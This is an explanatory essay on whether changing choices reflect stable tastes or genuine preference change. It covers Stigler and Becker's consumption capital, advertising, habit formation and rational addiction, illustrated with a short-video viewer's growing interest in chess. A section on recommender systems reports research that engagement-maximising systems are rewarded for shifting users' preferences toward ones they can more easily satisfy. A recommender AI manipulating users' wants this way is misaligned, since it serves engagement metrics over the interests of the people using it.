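# Stable Preferences with Consumption Capital versus Genuine Preference Change

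## When a viewer's choices change: the possible explanations

People often choose something more after encountering it many times. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists describe such changes in two broad ways. In the first, which the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker set out in 1977, a person's tastes stay the same, but her knowledge, her skill, her habits or the prices she faces change. In the second, at least some changes in her choices reflect changes in what she wants. The dispute began well before the internet, but recommender systems have given it practical importance. This software selects and orders items for each user of a video, music or news service, usually by predicting what that user will do. Critics say it changes what people want, and whether they are right depends partly on which description fits.

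Take a viewer of a short-video app that plays one clip at a time. At first she plays 1 in 10 of the chess videos that the app recommends and swipes past the rest. The chess videos keep coming, and after a month she plays 5 in 10. There are five candidate explanations:

- The feed now offers more chess videos, or better ones.
- The recommender system has learned what she already liked.
- She has learned what chess videos are like.
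- She has built up a skill or a habit, so that a chess video now gives her more than it used to.
- She now wants something different from what she wanted a month ago.

Several of these explanations can be true at once, and the cause may also be something outside the app, such as a friend taking up the game.

### Changes in the feed

A larger supply of chess videos cannot explain the viewer's change by itself. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, split what a person watches into two factors:

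videos played = videos recommended × play rate

If the app triples its chess recommendations from 20 a week to 60 while the play rate stays at 1 in 10, she watches 6 chess videos a week instead of 2. Someone who counted only the videos watched would mistake the extra recommendations for a growing interest in chess. But her play rate actually rose from 1 in 10 to 5 in 10, so something besides the number of recommendations must explain that rise.

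The choice of videos could change her play rate by itself. Suppose the system shows her 60 chess videos each week, and she always plays 6 in 10 of the clips of fast games and none of the lectures on openings. In the first week the system shows her 10 clips and 50 lectures, and she plays 6 of the 60. By the last week it shows her 50 clips and 10 lectures, and she plays 30. Her play rate for chess has risen from 1 in 10 to 5 in 10 even though nothing about her has changed.

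A viewer's choices also depend on what surrounds a video. "Exposure" is whatever a system puts in front of a person, whether or not she chooses it, and engineers know it as a source of error. According to *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025), uneven exposure and uneven competition between items can affect the preferences a model infers from choices. The paper tests robustness to exposure by varying the exposure of 25 items and comparing the models trained on each version of the data. A robust model should infer the same preferences from both versions.

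Luo and colleagues looked for these effects in a large experiment. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms boosted the ranking of clips in which celebrities urged viewers to go to sleep, between 1 and 5 a.m. Eligible users were chosen at random, and each received at most one boosted clip. Their late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week and was still 3.6% above the comparison group's eight weeks later. Their feeds shifted towards categories that were correlated with celebrity content in earlier viewing, as one would expect if the system had updated its estimates of users' tastes. Play rates also rose in almost every category, but not clearly more in celebrity-related ones.

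Luo and colleagues attribute the higher play rates mainly to better matching of videos to people within each category. They argue against persuasion, novelty and habit because the effects lasted and because the feed changed in a structured way across 38 categories. Their case against habit looks the weakest. A habit of staying up with the phone would also last for weeks, and it would raise play rates for whatever the feed contained. Live-stream viewing, which is outside the short-video recommender, did not change, which is evidence against a general attachment to the app. But a higher play rate for sports videos could reflect either a better choice of sports videos or a greater readiness to watch them. The randomisation establishes that the campaign raised viewing, but how it did so is still an inference.

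### Changes in the viewer

Perhaps the viewer had simply guessed wrong about chess videos. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, model a consumer of this kind. Her enjoyment of an experience at time *t* is

u_t = α + x_t′β + ε_t

Here x_t lists the features of what she consumed, β is what each feature is truly worth to her, α is a baseline she knows, and ε_t is random noise. β never changes, but she does not know it and estimates it from her past experiences, as a statistician fits a regression line. If a chess video is worth 7 to her and she first guessed 2, she watches more chess videos as her guess improves.

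A month of exposure may not improve her estimate of how much she enjoys chess, however. Suppose every chess video has the same presenter, and she overrates the presenter by exactly as much as she underrates chess. The videos are then, on average, as enjoyable as she expected, so she has no reason to revise either estimate. Della Lena and colleagues show that a provider who knows a consumer's errors can design bundles that keep her from correcting them, whereas she learns the most when goods are offered one at a time. In their model, how the experiences vary matters more than how many there are.

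Skill changes what a viewer can enjoy, whereas learning in this sense shows her that chess videos would have pleased her all along. A viewer who has gained skill would not have enjoyed the same clip a month earlier, because she could not see why a player gave up a queen. She may have wanted absorbing entertainment throughout, and chess now supplies more of it. Habit can form without any understanding of the game. Once watching chess at eleven at night has become routine, an evening without it feels like a small loss. Economists in Stigler and Becker's tradition treat both skill and habit as consumption capital, a stock left by past consumption that changes what present consumption yields.

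The last explanation, a genuine change in preference, is the hardest to define. Suppose someone had told the viewer at the start, fully and accurately, what watching chess would be like with the skill she has now, and she had still preferred her cooking videos. Today, given the same description, she prefers the chess. Neither new information nor new skill explains the reversal, since the description already covered both.

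### Preference, utility and revealed preference

A preference (here also called a "taste") is a person's ranking of options, as when the viewer prefers a chess video to a cooking video. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats it as a subjective comparative evaluation. A preference therefore differs from a belief, which concerns matters of fact, and from a judgement that one thing is good on its own.

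Whether a viewer's preferences have changed depends largely on what she is ranking. In the encyclopedia's example, whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to make a fire, a shelter or a sculpture. Similarly, a viewer can rank videos, or she can rank the things that videos give her, such as absorption or company. Her ranking of videos changes if she learns about chess, gains skill or comes to want different things. Her ranking of what videos give her changes only in the last case. Economists who hold that tastes are stable usually mean this second kind of ranking. Philosophers make a related distinction with the term "fundamental preference", which means a preference over fully described outcomes. New information about the world would not change such a preference. For example, a person who buys fluoride toothpaste and then stops believing that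 fluoride prevents cavities will switch brands, but her preference for healthy teeth will not change.

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, define preference more broadly, as any mental process, conscious or automatic, that brings about liking or disliking. They include habits among the automatic processes, so by their definition a viewer with a new chess habit already has new preferences. Two researchers could therefore agree on every fact about her and still disagree about whether her preferences had changed, so it helps to check whether they define the word the same way before treating their disagreement as one about evidence.

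A utility function is a formula that gives higher numbers to options a person ranks higher. If the viewer prefers chess to cooking, the numbers 2 and 1 represent that, and so do 200 and 5. In this basic use, the numbers show only the order of the options, not how much pleasure each gives. Other uses go beyond ranking. Della Lena and colleagues, for example, treat utility as enjoyment that a person experiences and learns from.

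Revealed preference is the inference of a person's rankings from her choices. If the viewer plays a chess video when she could have played a cooking video, we infer that she ranks chess at least as high. Recommender systems depend on such inferences. According to Franklin and colleagues, developers have largely abandoned users' own ratings because past behaviour predicts future behaviour better than ratings do.

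Jacobs (2016), in *Accounting for Changing Tastes*, points out that inferring preferences from choices requires assuming that the chooser perceived everything relevant about her options, and that combining several choices also requires assuming that the context made no difference. Both assumptions are harder to defend when a feed plays one clip at a time. When the viewer swipes past a chess video, she rejects it in favour of a next clip that she cannot yet see.

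Suppose that last month the viewer chose cooking videos over chess videos, and this month she chooses chess over cooking. No single strict ranking of the two fits both choices, so either she is inconsistent or her ranking has changed. Jacobs observes that we cannot test for inconsistency without assuming that her ranking has stayed the same. Testing for a change in her ranking likewise requires assuming that she is consistent.

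Choices also do not fully match other measures of what people like. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of personalised news recommenders, found that the category readers clicked most was among their stated preferences about 77% of the time. Stated preferences captured the main interests but missed much of the remaining variation in clicks. Clicks were also spread less evenly across categories than the news on display, scoring 0.540 against 0.835 on an entropy scale where higher values mean a more even spread. Whether a researcher concludes that readers' preferences have changed may therefore depend on which measure they use.

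### What data could settle

Econometricians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of a given kind would fix one answer for it, which is roughly the test Lewbel (2018) gives in *The Identification Zoo*. Two models are observationally equivalent if they predict the same data of a given kind, so that data cannot distinguish between them. In an early example Lewbel describes, Philip Wright recognised in 1915 that an apparent upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron was really a supply curve traced out by shifts in demand.

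If a log records only whether a viewer played or skipped each chess video, a change in the viewer's choices is as consistent with a change in the videos as with a change in the viewer. Recording each video's title might help distinguish the two explanations, but collecting more of the same data would not.

An experiment could go further by flipping a coin for each of many viewers to decide who gets a month of chess recommendations, then showing everyone the same fixed set of chess videos. The fixed set rules out better videos and better matching as explanations of any difference in play rates, and the coin flip balances outside causes, such as friends who play, across the two groups. The difference in average play rates is then the average effect of the month's exposure on the viewers themselves. Lewbel stresses that identification requires a model even in experiments. Here one would have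 to assume, among other things, that viewers did not drop out selectively and that neither group influenced the other.

Such an experiment would not rule out learning, skill or habit, or changed wants. Forecasts could help identify learning, since a viewer who had misjudged chess videos should have predicted less enjoyment than she later reported. A quiz could show whether her understanding of the game had grown. But she may have gained skill and come to want different things in the same month, and a fixed ranking that takes skill as an input can produce the same choices as a ranking that changes.

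Asking a viewer why her choices changed may not settle the question. Jacobs gives two reasons from psychology. People gather experience partly without noticing, so they may be unable to say whether new information or new preferences changed their behaviour. They also like to think of themselves as consistent, so they may attribute their new behaviour to a change in their circumstances when they themselves have changed.

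The choice between the last two explanations may depend only on how one writes the model, not on any fact. Jacobs writes that whether preferences are stable is, strictly speaking, "a matter of definition". When behaviour changes, an economist can say that the utility function has changed. She can also look for something else that changed over the same period and add it to the function, which then stays fixed. If she finds nothing, she can assume that an unobserved factor changed, and Jacobs gives Stigler and Becker's human capital as the prime example. Defenders of stable tastes had complained that changing preferences could be used to explain any observation. Jacobs replies that the same complaint applies to stable preferences if the modeller can make them as complex as she likes.

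The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists reasons to think that preferences do change. Behaviour changes with hormones, blood sugar and age, and most people remember wanting things as children that they no longer want. Self-restraint is also hard to make sense of unless a person's motives can really change. The strength of these reasons depends on what a preference is. Some economists hold that a preference is only a summary of a pattern of choices. On that view, if two models fit every choice the viewer makes or would make, neither can be more correct than the other. Others hold that a preference is a state of mind that helps to cause her choices. There could then be a fact about whether her preference had changed, even if no record of her viewing could establish it.

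### The charge against recommender systems

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content exists for them. Training a system to maximise engagement over a long period therefore rewards it for moving users towards those preferences. If the app has far more chess than cooking, a viewer who has come to want chess is easier to keep. The usual measures of engagement would count her plays the same whether the app had served her existing wants or replaced them.

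Whether the charge holds in her case depends on the explanation. If the system only learned what she already liked, it did not change her wants. If she learned about chess or became good at following it, the app did change her, though in a way she might well have endorsed given what she wanted before. If her wants themselves changed, the problem is harder, because she may judge the month differently now than she would have at its start. Franklin and colleagues add that designers of such influences often defend them as only affecting behaviour while leaving every option open. That defence does not cover an influence on preferences.

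Franklin and colleagues think it is clear that these systems change behaviour, but less clear that they change preferences. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of undesirable preference influence in practice "has yet to be measured". Their experiments used simulated users whose preferences changed according to rules taken from earlier work.

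## Stable tastes and consumption capital

The best-known defence of fixed tastes is *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Stigler and Becker, 1977), whose title means that there is no disputing about tastes. Stigler and Becker begin by distinguishing two readings of this maxim. On the usual reading, we can criticise a man for satisfying his desires inefficiently, but we cannot argue him out of the desires themselves. Economists who read the maxim this way tend to leave the origin of tastes to others. Milton Friedman, whom Jacobs quotes, thought that psychologists should study how wants form and that economists should trace the consequences of whatever wants people have.

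Stigler and Becker hold that people don't argue about tastes, just as they don't argue about the Rocky Mountains, because both are stable over time and the same for everyone. On this view, an economist who sees behaviour change should keep looking for a change in prices or incomes, however well hidden, and never attribute the behaviour to a change in tastes.

Stigler and Becker admit that they cannot directly prove that tastes are stable, and that anyone can list behaviour this view does not yet explain, such as the rarity of polygynous families in the modern era. They propose to choose between assuming stable tastes and assuming changing ones by their "comparative analytical productivities", meaning which assumption yields more useful results. They then try to use stable tastes to explain four kinds of behaviour that seem to require changing ones: addiction, custom, advertising and fashion.

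### The household as a producer

In the older theory of demand, people get utility from the goods they buy. Stigler and Becker instead treat the household as a small factory, which combines goods with time and skill to make the things its members finally enjoy. They call these things commodities. The household maximises

U = U(Z₁, …, Z_m), where Z_i = f_i(X_i, t_i, S_i, Y_i)

The function f_i gives the amount of commodity *i*, Z_i, produced from purchased goods X_i, time t_i, skill and other human capital S_i, and all other inputs Y_i. The function U represents tastes and never changes. As skill changes, the same goods and time can produce more or less of the commodity.

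Nobody sells a finished commodity, so it has no market price, but it has a shadow price, the full cost of making one more unit. Suppose a dinner takes $10 of ingredients and an hour of cooking, and the cook could have earned $20 in that hour. The dinner's shadow price is then $30. If practice cuts the cooking time to half an hour, the shadow price falls to $20, even though the ingredients still cost $10. The cook may well start eating at home more often, and an observer who knew only the price of ingredients would conclude that he had come to like home cooking more.

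### Why good music grows on people

Stigler and Becker take their main example from Alfred Marshall, the Victorian economist, who wrote that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Marshall regarded this as a change in the man himself. Stigler and Becker give the listener an unchanging utility function U(M, Z), where M is music appreciation and Z is every other commodity, and they let

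M = M(t, S)

Here t is time spent on music and S is the listener's stock of music capital, which we can think of as a trained ear. More time produces more appreciation, and a better ear makes each hour more productive. The stock at age *j* depends on education, E, and on all the appreciation that came before:

S_j = h(M_{j−1}, M_{j−2}, …, E_j)

Stigler and Becker call an addiction beneficial if past appreciation raises the stock of consumption capital. The skill explanation of the viewer's new choices applies this idea to chess instead of music.

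The listener weighs music against everything else in the usual way, choosing amounts at which the ratio of marginal utilities (the gain from one more unit of each) equals the ratio of shadow prices. The shadow price of music appreciation is

π = w/MP − A

where w is her hourly wage and MP is the extra appreciation she gets from one more hour. If she earns $20 an hour and another hour yields 2 units, a unit costs her $10 of time today. But producing that unit also trains her ear, so she will need less time to reach the same level of appreciation in later years. A is the value today of all that saved time. If the saving comes to 12 minutes, A is $4 (leaving out interest), and the unit really costs her $6.

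A is positive because present enjoyment is also an investment. It shrinks towards zero with age, since an old listener has few years left to use a better ear. A smaller A means a higher price, which works against Stigler and Becker's conclusion. They argue that at young ages the growth of skill outweighs the shrinking of A, and they then assume, for the sake of argument, that the price keeps falling throughout life. If it does, the listener consumes more music appreciation as she grows older because its price to her has fallen, while her ranking of it against other things stays the same. The same model explains why educated people listen to more "good" music, which the article drily equates with the music that educated people like.

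### Skill, elasticity and heroin

A better ear increases a listener's music appreciation, but not necessarily her hours of listening, because she needs less time to get the same appreciation. Whether her hours rise or fall depends on how strongly her demand for appreciation responds to its lower price.

Take the simplest recipe, M = S·t, and ignore A. One more hour now yields S units of appreciation, so the shadow price is w/S. Suppose that her demand for appreciation has a constant elasticity *e*, which means that a 1% fall in the price raises the quantity she wants by about *e*%. With her wage and all other prices unchanged,

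M varies as S^e, and t = M/S varies as S^(e−1)

If her skill doubles and *e* is 2, her appreciation quadruples and her listening time doubles. If *e* is 0.5, her appreciation still rises, by about 41%, but her listening time falls by about 29%. Stigler and Becker expected this result to surprise their readers. Listening should grow with exposure only among people whose demand for music appreciation is highly elastic.

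Harmful addiction reverses the signs. Past consumption reduces the stock, and the shadow price becomes w/MP + A, because each unit consumed today raises the cost of producing later units. Stigler and Becker's example is "euphoria", which a user produces with heroin. As the stock of "euphoric capital" falls, each dose produces less euphoria. If the stock halves and *e* is 0.5, heroin use rises by about 41% and euphoria falls by about 29%, with no change in the user's tastes.

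| Stock of capital | Elasticity *e* | Commodity enjoyed | Time or goods used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 2 | × 4 | × 2 |
| Doubles | 1 | × 2 | No change |
| Doubles | 0.5 | Up 41% | Down 29% |
| Halves | 0.5 | Down 29% | Up 41% |
| Halves | 2 | Down 75% | Down 50% |

Stigler and Becker argue that heroin use grows with exposure because demand for euphoria was inelastic to begin with, whereas the common view is that addiction makes users insensitive to price. In their account, if someone spends more and more time or money on an activity, a high elasticity suggests that the addiction is beneficial and a low one that it is harmful. They therefore predict that taxing an addictive good, or imprisoning those who sell it, would greatly reduce its use by beneficial addicts but would mostly make harmful addicts poorer.

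"Harmful" here means only that past consumption lowers the stock, and Stigler and Becker add that such consumption may still be wise. In their model, a user who accurately foresees the consequences and takes heroin anyway is better off than if someone stopped him. That conclusion follows from assuming accurate foresight and a single fixed utility function, and the article offers no evidence that actual users fit these assumptions. Becker and Kevin Murphy later expanded the sketch into a full theory of rational addiction.

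### Advertising

Stigler and Becker thought that advertising was perhaps the most important case in which people appeal to changing tastes. They were arguing against John Kenneth Galbraith, who wrote in *The Affluent Society* (1958) that the central function of advertising is to "bring into being wants that previously did not exist". Galbraith concluded that we cannot treat consumers' desires as independent of the firms that try to satisfy them.

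Stigler and Becker reply with a model in which an advertisement changes what a consumer expects to get from a product. In its simplest form,

Z = g(A)·x

where x is the quantity of the product, A is now the amount of advertising (no longer the investment return), and g is how much of the commodity Z each unit of the product yields. If the product costs p, the shadow price of the commodity is p/g. More advertising raises g and so lowers that price.

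Suppose a bracelet costs $100 and gives its wearer 2 units of prestige, so prestige costs her $50 a unit. A campaign raises g, the prestige from each bracelet, from 2 to 2.5 units, which lowers the cost to $40 a unit. She buys more prestige, though she values it as she did before. If furs, large cars and elaborate parties keep the price of prestige at $50 a unit, the jeweller can also raise the bracelet's price to $125.

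Stigler and Becker say that the knowledge advertising produces can be "real or fancied", and in their formula the shadow price falls either way. This doesn't matter for predicting purchases, because people act on the prices they believe they face. But a false belief lowers only the believed price. Someone who pays $10 for a useless cold remedy, thinking it prevents two colds, believes she has paid $5 for each cold prevented, when she has actually paid $10 and prevented none. The bracelet is different, because it may really bring its buyer more prestige if other people have seen the campaign too.

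Stigler and Becker also doubt that one can sort advertisements by content into informative and persuasive ones. A plain and accurate offer of a genuine dollar bill for ten cents would be highly persuasive. The boast that Napoleon would have beaten Wellington with the advertiser's machine gun contains some information, namely that nobody had machine guns in 1814.

The model yields a result that the older theory did not. In that theory, a firm in a perfectly competitive market has no reason to advertise, since it can already sell all it makes at the market price. In Stigler and Becker's model, a firm may be the only maker of its bracelet and still compete with every other source of prestige, and it gains by advertising. Its extra revenue from one more unit of advertising is

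π·g′·X·(1 − 1/e)

where π is the price of the commodity, g′ is the increase in g, X is the firm's output and *e* is the elasticity of demand for the commodity it supplies. With an elasticity of 2 the firm keeps half of the potential gain, and with an elasticity of 10 it keeps nine-tenths. More competition can therefore mean more advertising. A footnote concedes that this might fail if firms in competitive markets find it harder to make their products stand out.

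None of this refutes Galbraith, because Stigler and Becker claim only that it is "neither necessary nor useful" to say that advertising changes tastes, not that it never does. Bagwell's (2003) survey, *The Economic Analysis of Advertising*, distinguishes three views. On the persuasive view, which is close to Galbraith's, advertising alters tastes, makes demand less sensitive to price and so leads to higher prices. On the informative view, it tells people about products and prices and makes demand more sensitive to price. On the complementary view, tastes are stable and advertising enters into them directly, making the product more worth consuming, as butter does for bread. Stigler and Becker's bracelet example fits this third view. Bagwell finds strong evidence that no single view holds in all settings.

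Becker and Murphy (1993) develop the complementary view further in *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad*, which treats advertisements and the goods they promote as complements within "stable metautility functions". A person consumes the advertisement itself, and it may please or annoy her.

The economist John Quiggin (2006), in *Becker and Murphy on advertising*, points out that this also covers advertising that makes consumers worse off. An advertisement can make a new pair of shoes feel glamorous, but one that makes people discontented with what they already own can sell just as many. The first leaves buyers better off than before, while the second leaves them worse off. On Becker and Murphy's theory, consumers will pay for advertising that is a good, but someone has to pay or force them to take in advertising that is a bad. Quiggin concludes that most advertising is a bad.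 The 1977 model allowed for this possibility, since g could depend on other firms' advertising, but Stigler and Becker simplified it by assuming that a campaign does not affect the value of competitors' products.

Like an advertiser, a recommender system determines what people encounter. In this model, placing chess videos high in a feed could raise g if the viewer takes the placement as a sign that she will enjoy them. But a recommended video is usually the product itself rather than an advertisement for it, so watching could also add to her skill, as listening does for the music lover. Either way, she gets more absorption from the same amount of viewing, and Stigler and Becker would see no need to assume that her tastes have changed.

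### Custom and fashion

Stigler and Becker explain custom by the cost of making decisions. A shopper can look for the best price every time she buys something, or she can go back to the same shop and search only now and then. If a search costs C, the item costs p just after a search, and the price she pays creeps up by a fraction δ with each purchase, the cheapest plan is to search once in every

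r = √(2C/(δp))

purchases. When a search takes $9 worth of time, the item costs $50 and the price creeps up by 1%, she should search once in every six purchases. To anyone watching, her loyalty to the shop looks like mere habit.

Stigler and Becker explain the conservatism of the old in a similar way. Older people have skills that suit the world they grew up in, and fewer years in which to profit from learning new ones. When economic development changes that world permanently, the young adapt faster even if they have the same preferences as the old.

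Stigler and Becker think that even fashion, which looks like the hardest case, is consistent with stable tastes, because people buy fashionable things to gain social distinction and their desire for distinction is constant. A person's distinction is R = D + h, where D comes from her social surroundings and h from her own efforts. When her neighbours take up a new style, D falls, and she has to make more effort to keep R the same. The theory predicts more attention to fashion in rich countries than in poor ones, and more fashion in clothes than in car pistons, which are hidden from view.

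However, many different things can supply distinction. Stigler and Becker's list includes gifts to charity and prestigious occupations as well as clothes, so a person could give up fashion for philanthropy without any change in tastes defined this way. The more broadly a commodity is defined, the less any change in behaviour can count as evidence against stable tastes.

### More than a change in language?

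Stigler and Becker insist that their treatment of advertising is "more than a simple change in language", but several critics have doubted that this is true of their approach as a whole. In "Are All Tastes Constant and Identical?" (1989), Tyler Cowen compared the statement that listening to music changes the ability of music to produce relaxation with the statement that it changes the taste for music. In the passage that Jacobs quotes, Cowen finds no radical difference between them and suggests that the first may be just as arbitrary as the second. The recipe M = S·t, which turns the utility function into U(S·t, Z), shows why. The listener makes the same choices whether we treat S as part of the recipe, so that her tastes are constant and her skill has grown, or as the weight she puts on an hour of music, so that her taste for such hours has grown.

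The economist Joel Sobel added in 2005 that a modeller can freely choose the amount of human capital, the form of the recipes and even the list of commodities. Jacobs thinks this freedom makes the approach by itself practically irrefutable.

Gene Callahan, an Austrian-school economics writer, goes further in a Mises Daily essay that borrows its target's title, *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*. According to Callahan, Stigler and Becker have defined changes of taste out of existence by relabelling every one as a change in consumption capital. If tastes never change and never differ, he argues, they can never help to explain anything, and it is a mystery why English has a word for them. He answers the common defence that economists should avoid tastes because nobody can observe them by saying that nobody can observe consumption capital either.

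He also objects to the account of heroin, asking where a user's inelastic demand comes from if not from a strong taste for euphoria. Stigler and Becker can answer that it does come from such a taste, but one that the user had before he tried the drug. This is at least a definite claim about the order of events, though they offer no evidence for it.

Their best reply to the charge that the model is empty is that it rules out some behaviour. A change in tastes could push behaviour in any direction at any time, but under the law of demand, a rise in a commodity's shadow price must reduce consumption of it. Economists can also estimate the elasticity that separates beneficial from harmful addiction. Suppose the prices of all the inputs to music appreciation, now and in the future, rise by a known 10%. If appreciation doubles whenever all its inputs double, the shadow price also rises by 10%,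 and an immediate 5% fall in the inputs implies an elasticity of about 0.5.

Suppose the same listener doubles her score on a test of musical understanding, and the score is a fair measure of S. Under the simple version of the model, her listening time should fall by about 29%. If it doubles instead, that version is wrong about her. A change in tastes would easily explain the extra hours.

The reply is a good one for any version of the model that someone has committed to in advance. It is much weaker for the approach in general, because when a listener doesn't fit the model, a defender can revise the recipe, bring back the investment return or say that the test measured the wrong skill. Pollak (2002) correctly identifies this limit in *Gary Becker's Contributions to Family and Household Economics*. For explaining behaviour, he writes, it is "mere semantics" whether we attribute differences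 to unobserved household technology or to unobserved tastes. His point is about what we cannot observe, so Stigler and Becker's approach has content to the extent that it ties the stock of capital to things we can measure, such as age, schooling and past listening.

Shadow prices can also depend on tastes. A better ear is worth more to someone who plans to listen for ten hours a week than to someone who plans to listen for one, so the investment return A depends partly on how much a person wants music. Pollak and Michael Wachter made the general point in 1975 that when a household produces several things at once, the shadow price of each can depend on the household's preferences as well as its circumstances. Listening produces both appreciation now and skill for later, and Stigler and Becker acknowledge in a footnote that their theory of addiction is in some ways a special case of joint production.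 An economist who explains a difference in behaviour by a difference in such prices may therefore be relying on a difference in tastes without noticing.

Stigler and Becker end by calling their hypothesis trivial, because it amounts to applying standard economic logic as widely as possible, and demanding, because it rules out passing hard problems on to psychologists. Read this way, it is a rule for doing research, and quite possibly a good one. A researcher who followed it would measure what the chess viewer had learned and how the viewer spent her evenings, instead of settling for "her tastes changed". But Stigler and Becker began by calling the hypothesis "an assertion about the world", and a rule can be useful for research without being true of everyone. If the researcher measured everything she could think of and found no change in the viewer's skill, information or circumstances, she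 would still have to keep looking. Since the rule never allows her to conclude that the viewer's wants changed, following it cannot show that they did not.

### Stable over time or alike across people

The comparison with the Rocky Mountains combines the claim that tastes do not change with the claim that they are the same for everyone. Either could be true without the other. One sister might always prefer chess and the other always prefer cooking. Or everyone might have the same tastes at the same age, but those tastes could change as people grow older.

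The claim that people have the same tastes is the easier of the two to challenge. Stigler and Becker say that assuming tastes differ has never clarified any significant behaviour, and they call such assumptions "a convenient crutch" for an analysis in trouble. Callahan asks why, if heroin users and music lovers have the same tastes, the users keep chasing a shrinking euphoria when they could enjoy growing returns from music, and why music lovers have not taken up heroin if it is still the better choice. Within the model, differences in education or in people's starting stocks of capital could explain this. But Stigler and Becker themselves say they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart.

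Caplan (2003), in *Stigler–Becker versus Myers–Briggs*, argues that personality research provides independent evidence of what people prefer. Economists' usual complaint that differences in preference "explain everything and therefore nothing" holds, he argues, only if there is no such evidence. If a questionnaire from years ago helps to predict what two people with the same income and schooling choose today, a difference in preferences helps to explain their choices. This evidence counts against the claim that people are alike, but it may support the claim that each person is stable, since an old questionnaire can predict present choices only if something about the person has lasted.

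Many economists assume that people care less about pleasures the further off they are. Stigler and Becker point out that this is also a kind of changing taste, because a person's desire for a dinner in 1984 would then grow as 1984 approached. They conclude that anyone who consistently assumes stable preferences should set the rate of impatience at zero. Few models in this literature do so, and Stigler and Becker's own equations for music allow a positive rate.

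Only the claim that tastes are stable over time matters for the argument about recommender systems, because an app could change what a viewer wants whether or not other people want the same things.

### Models in which tastes do change

Part of the case for stable tastes was that changing preferences could explain anything. Robert Michael and Becker made this complaint in 1973, on the grounds that no social science had a well-developed theory of how preferences form. Jacobs thinks this reasoning is no longer defensible, given all the models that now exist. It was open to question even in 1973, since W. M. Gorman had published a model of tastes and habits in 1967 and Pollak had followed in 1970. In these models, a person's past consumption changes her current tastes according to a stated rule.

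In one common version, past consumption sets a level that she has come to need, and only what she has above that level gives her utility. Suppose that she spends $100 a month on entertainment, and that half of whatever she spent on concerts last month now feels like a necessity. Call this necessary amount b. Her utility from spending x on concerts and z on everything else is

U = 0.1·log(x − b) + 0.9·log(z)

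which leads her to cover the necessary amount first and then to put a tenth of what remains into concerts. In the first month b is zero and she spends $10. In the second, b is $5 and she spends $14.50. In the third she spends about $16.50, and her spending eventually settles at a little over $18. Her budget and the price of concerts have been the same throughout. Her ranking of concerts against other entertainment has changed because b has changed, and the rule says by how much. A modeller who has fixed the rule in advance can no more explain everything than Stigler and Becker can once they have fixed a recipe.

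Pollak, in *Habit formation and long-run utility functions*, shows that for one broad family of habit models, a single unchanging ranking of goods describes where a person with habits settles only under particular conditions. He also gives a counterexample to an earlier conjecture by the economist C. C. von Weizsäcker.

Pollak's concert-goer differs from Stigler and Becker's music lover in two further ways. The music lover considers the future value of a trained ear when she decides how much to listen today, whereas Pollak, as Jacobs notes, made it a fundamental assumption that people do not take account of how their present purchases will alter their future preferences. Past listening also increases what the music lover gets from another hour of music, while the concert-goer would get less utility from the same $10 of concerts than in the first month. These differences come from the particular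 models, not from the choice between fixed and changing tastes. Past use reduces what Stigler and Becker's heroin user gets from the same amount of heroin, and other economists have written habit models in which people look ahead.

Pollak adds that the two descriptions can lead to different verdicts on a policy even when they predict the same behaviour. Suppose free concerts turn people into regular concert-goers. An economist who believes tastes are stable can judge the policy by one utility function, but one who believes the concerts changed people's tastes must first decide whether to judge it by the old tastes or the new ones.

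Becker's position changed after 1977. In 1976 he had listed stable preferences as one of the three foundations of the economic approach, together with maximising behaviour and market equilibrium. By Pollak's account, he later dropped it from the list, and from 1988 onwards he rejected stable preferences and offered new models of how preferences form. Yet Becker and Murphy were still writing about stable metautility functions in 1993. The two descriptions are compatible because a metautility function can include a person's past consumption, or the advertisements she has seen, as inputs. The function can then stay fixed while her ranking of the goods changes as it does in Pollak's models.

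## Rational addiction

Becker and Murphy's *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988) extends Stigler and Becker's account of heroin. By "rational", Becker and Murphy mean that a person follows a consistent plan to maximize her utility over her lifetime, with preferences that never change. They admit that addiction seems to be the opposite of rational behavior, but they claim that even strong addictions usually fit their definition.

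"A Theory of Rational Addiction" defines addiction much more broadly than a doctor would. A person is potentially addicted to a good if consuming more of it now leads her to consume more of it later. The paper's examples include work, music, television, religion and other people as well as cigarettes and cocaine, so someone with a growing chess habit could qualify too.

### The consumer's plan

At each moment the consumer's utility is

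u(y, c, S)

where c is her consumption of the possibly addictive good, y is her consumption of everything else, and S is her stock of consumption capital from past consumption of c. The function u stays the same throughout her life. The stock changes according to

dS/dt = c − δS

where δ is now the rate at which the effects of past consumption fade. If δ is 0.5 a year and a smoker's stock is 10, the stock loses 5 units a year, and she must smoke 5 units a year to keep it level.

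In the 1977 article, heroin use runs down a stock of "euphoric capital". In the 1988 theory, consumption always adds to the stock. An addiction is harmful if a larger stock lowers utility or earnings, and beneficial if it raises them, as with a love of music. In a harmful addiction, a given dose satisfies a heavy user less than a new user, an effect psychologists call tolerance.

The consumer chooses her whole path of consumption to maximise

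∫ e^(−σt) u(y, c, S) dt

over her lifetime, where σ is the rate at which she discounts the future. If σ is 0.5 a year, utility a year away counts for about 61% as much as utility today. She can borrow and save freely, but her lifetime spending cannot exceed her assets and earnings.

When she considers one more cigarette, she compares its marginal utility with its full price. This is the shadow price of the earlier theory, and for a harmful good it is p + A, where p is the market price and A is the value today of all the future harm. Suppose each unit of stock does harm worth h dollars a year. One unit smoked today adds one unit to the stock, of which e^(−δt) remains after t years. If she lives long enough for us to ignore the end of her life,

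A = ∫₀^∞ h·e^(−(σ+δ)t) dt = h/(σ + δ)

If a packet costs $10 and does $4 of harm a year at first, and σ and δ are both 0.5, then A is $4 and the full price is $14. For a more impatient smoker, with σ at 1.5, the full price is $12.

For a beneficial good, where A is subtracted, impatience makes the good seem more expensive. Becker and Murphy therefore expect alcoholics and drug addicts to care mostly about the present, and joggers and religious people to care more about the future.

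### Adjacent complementarity

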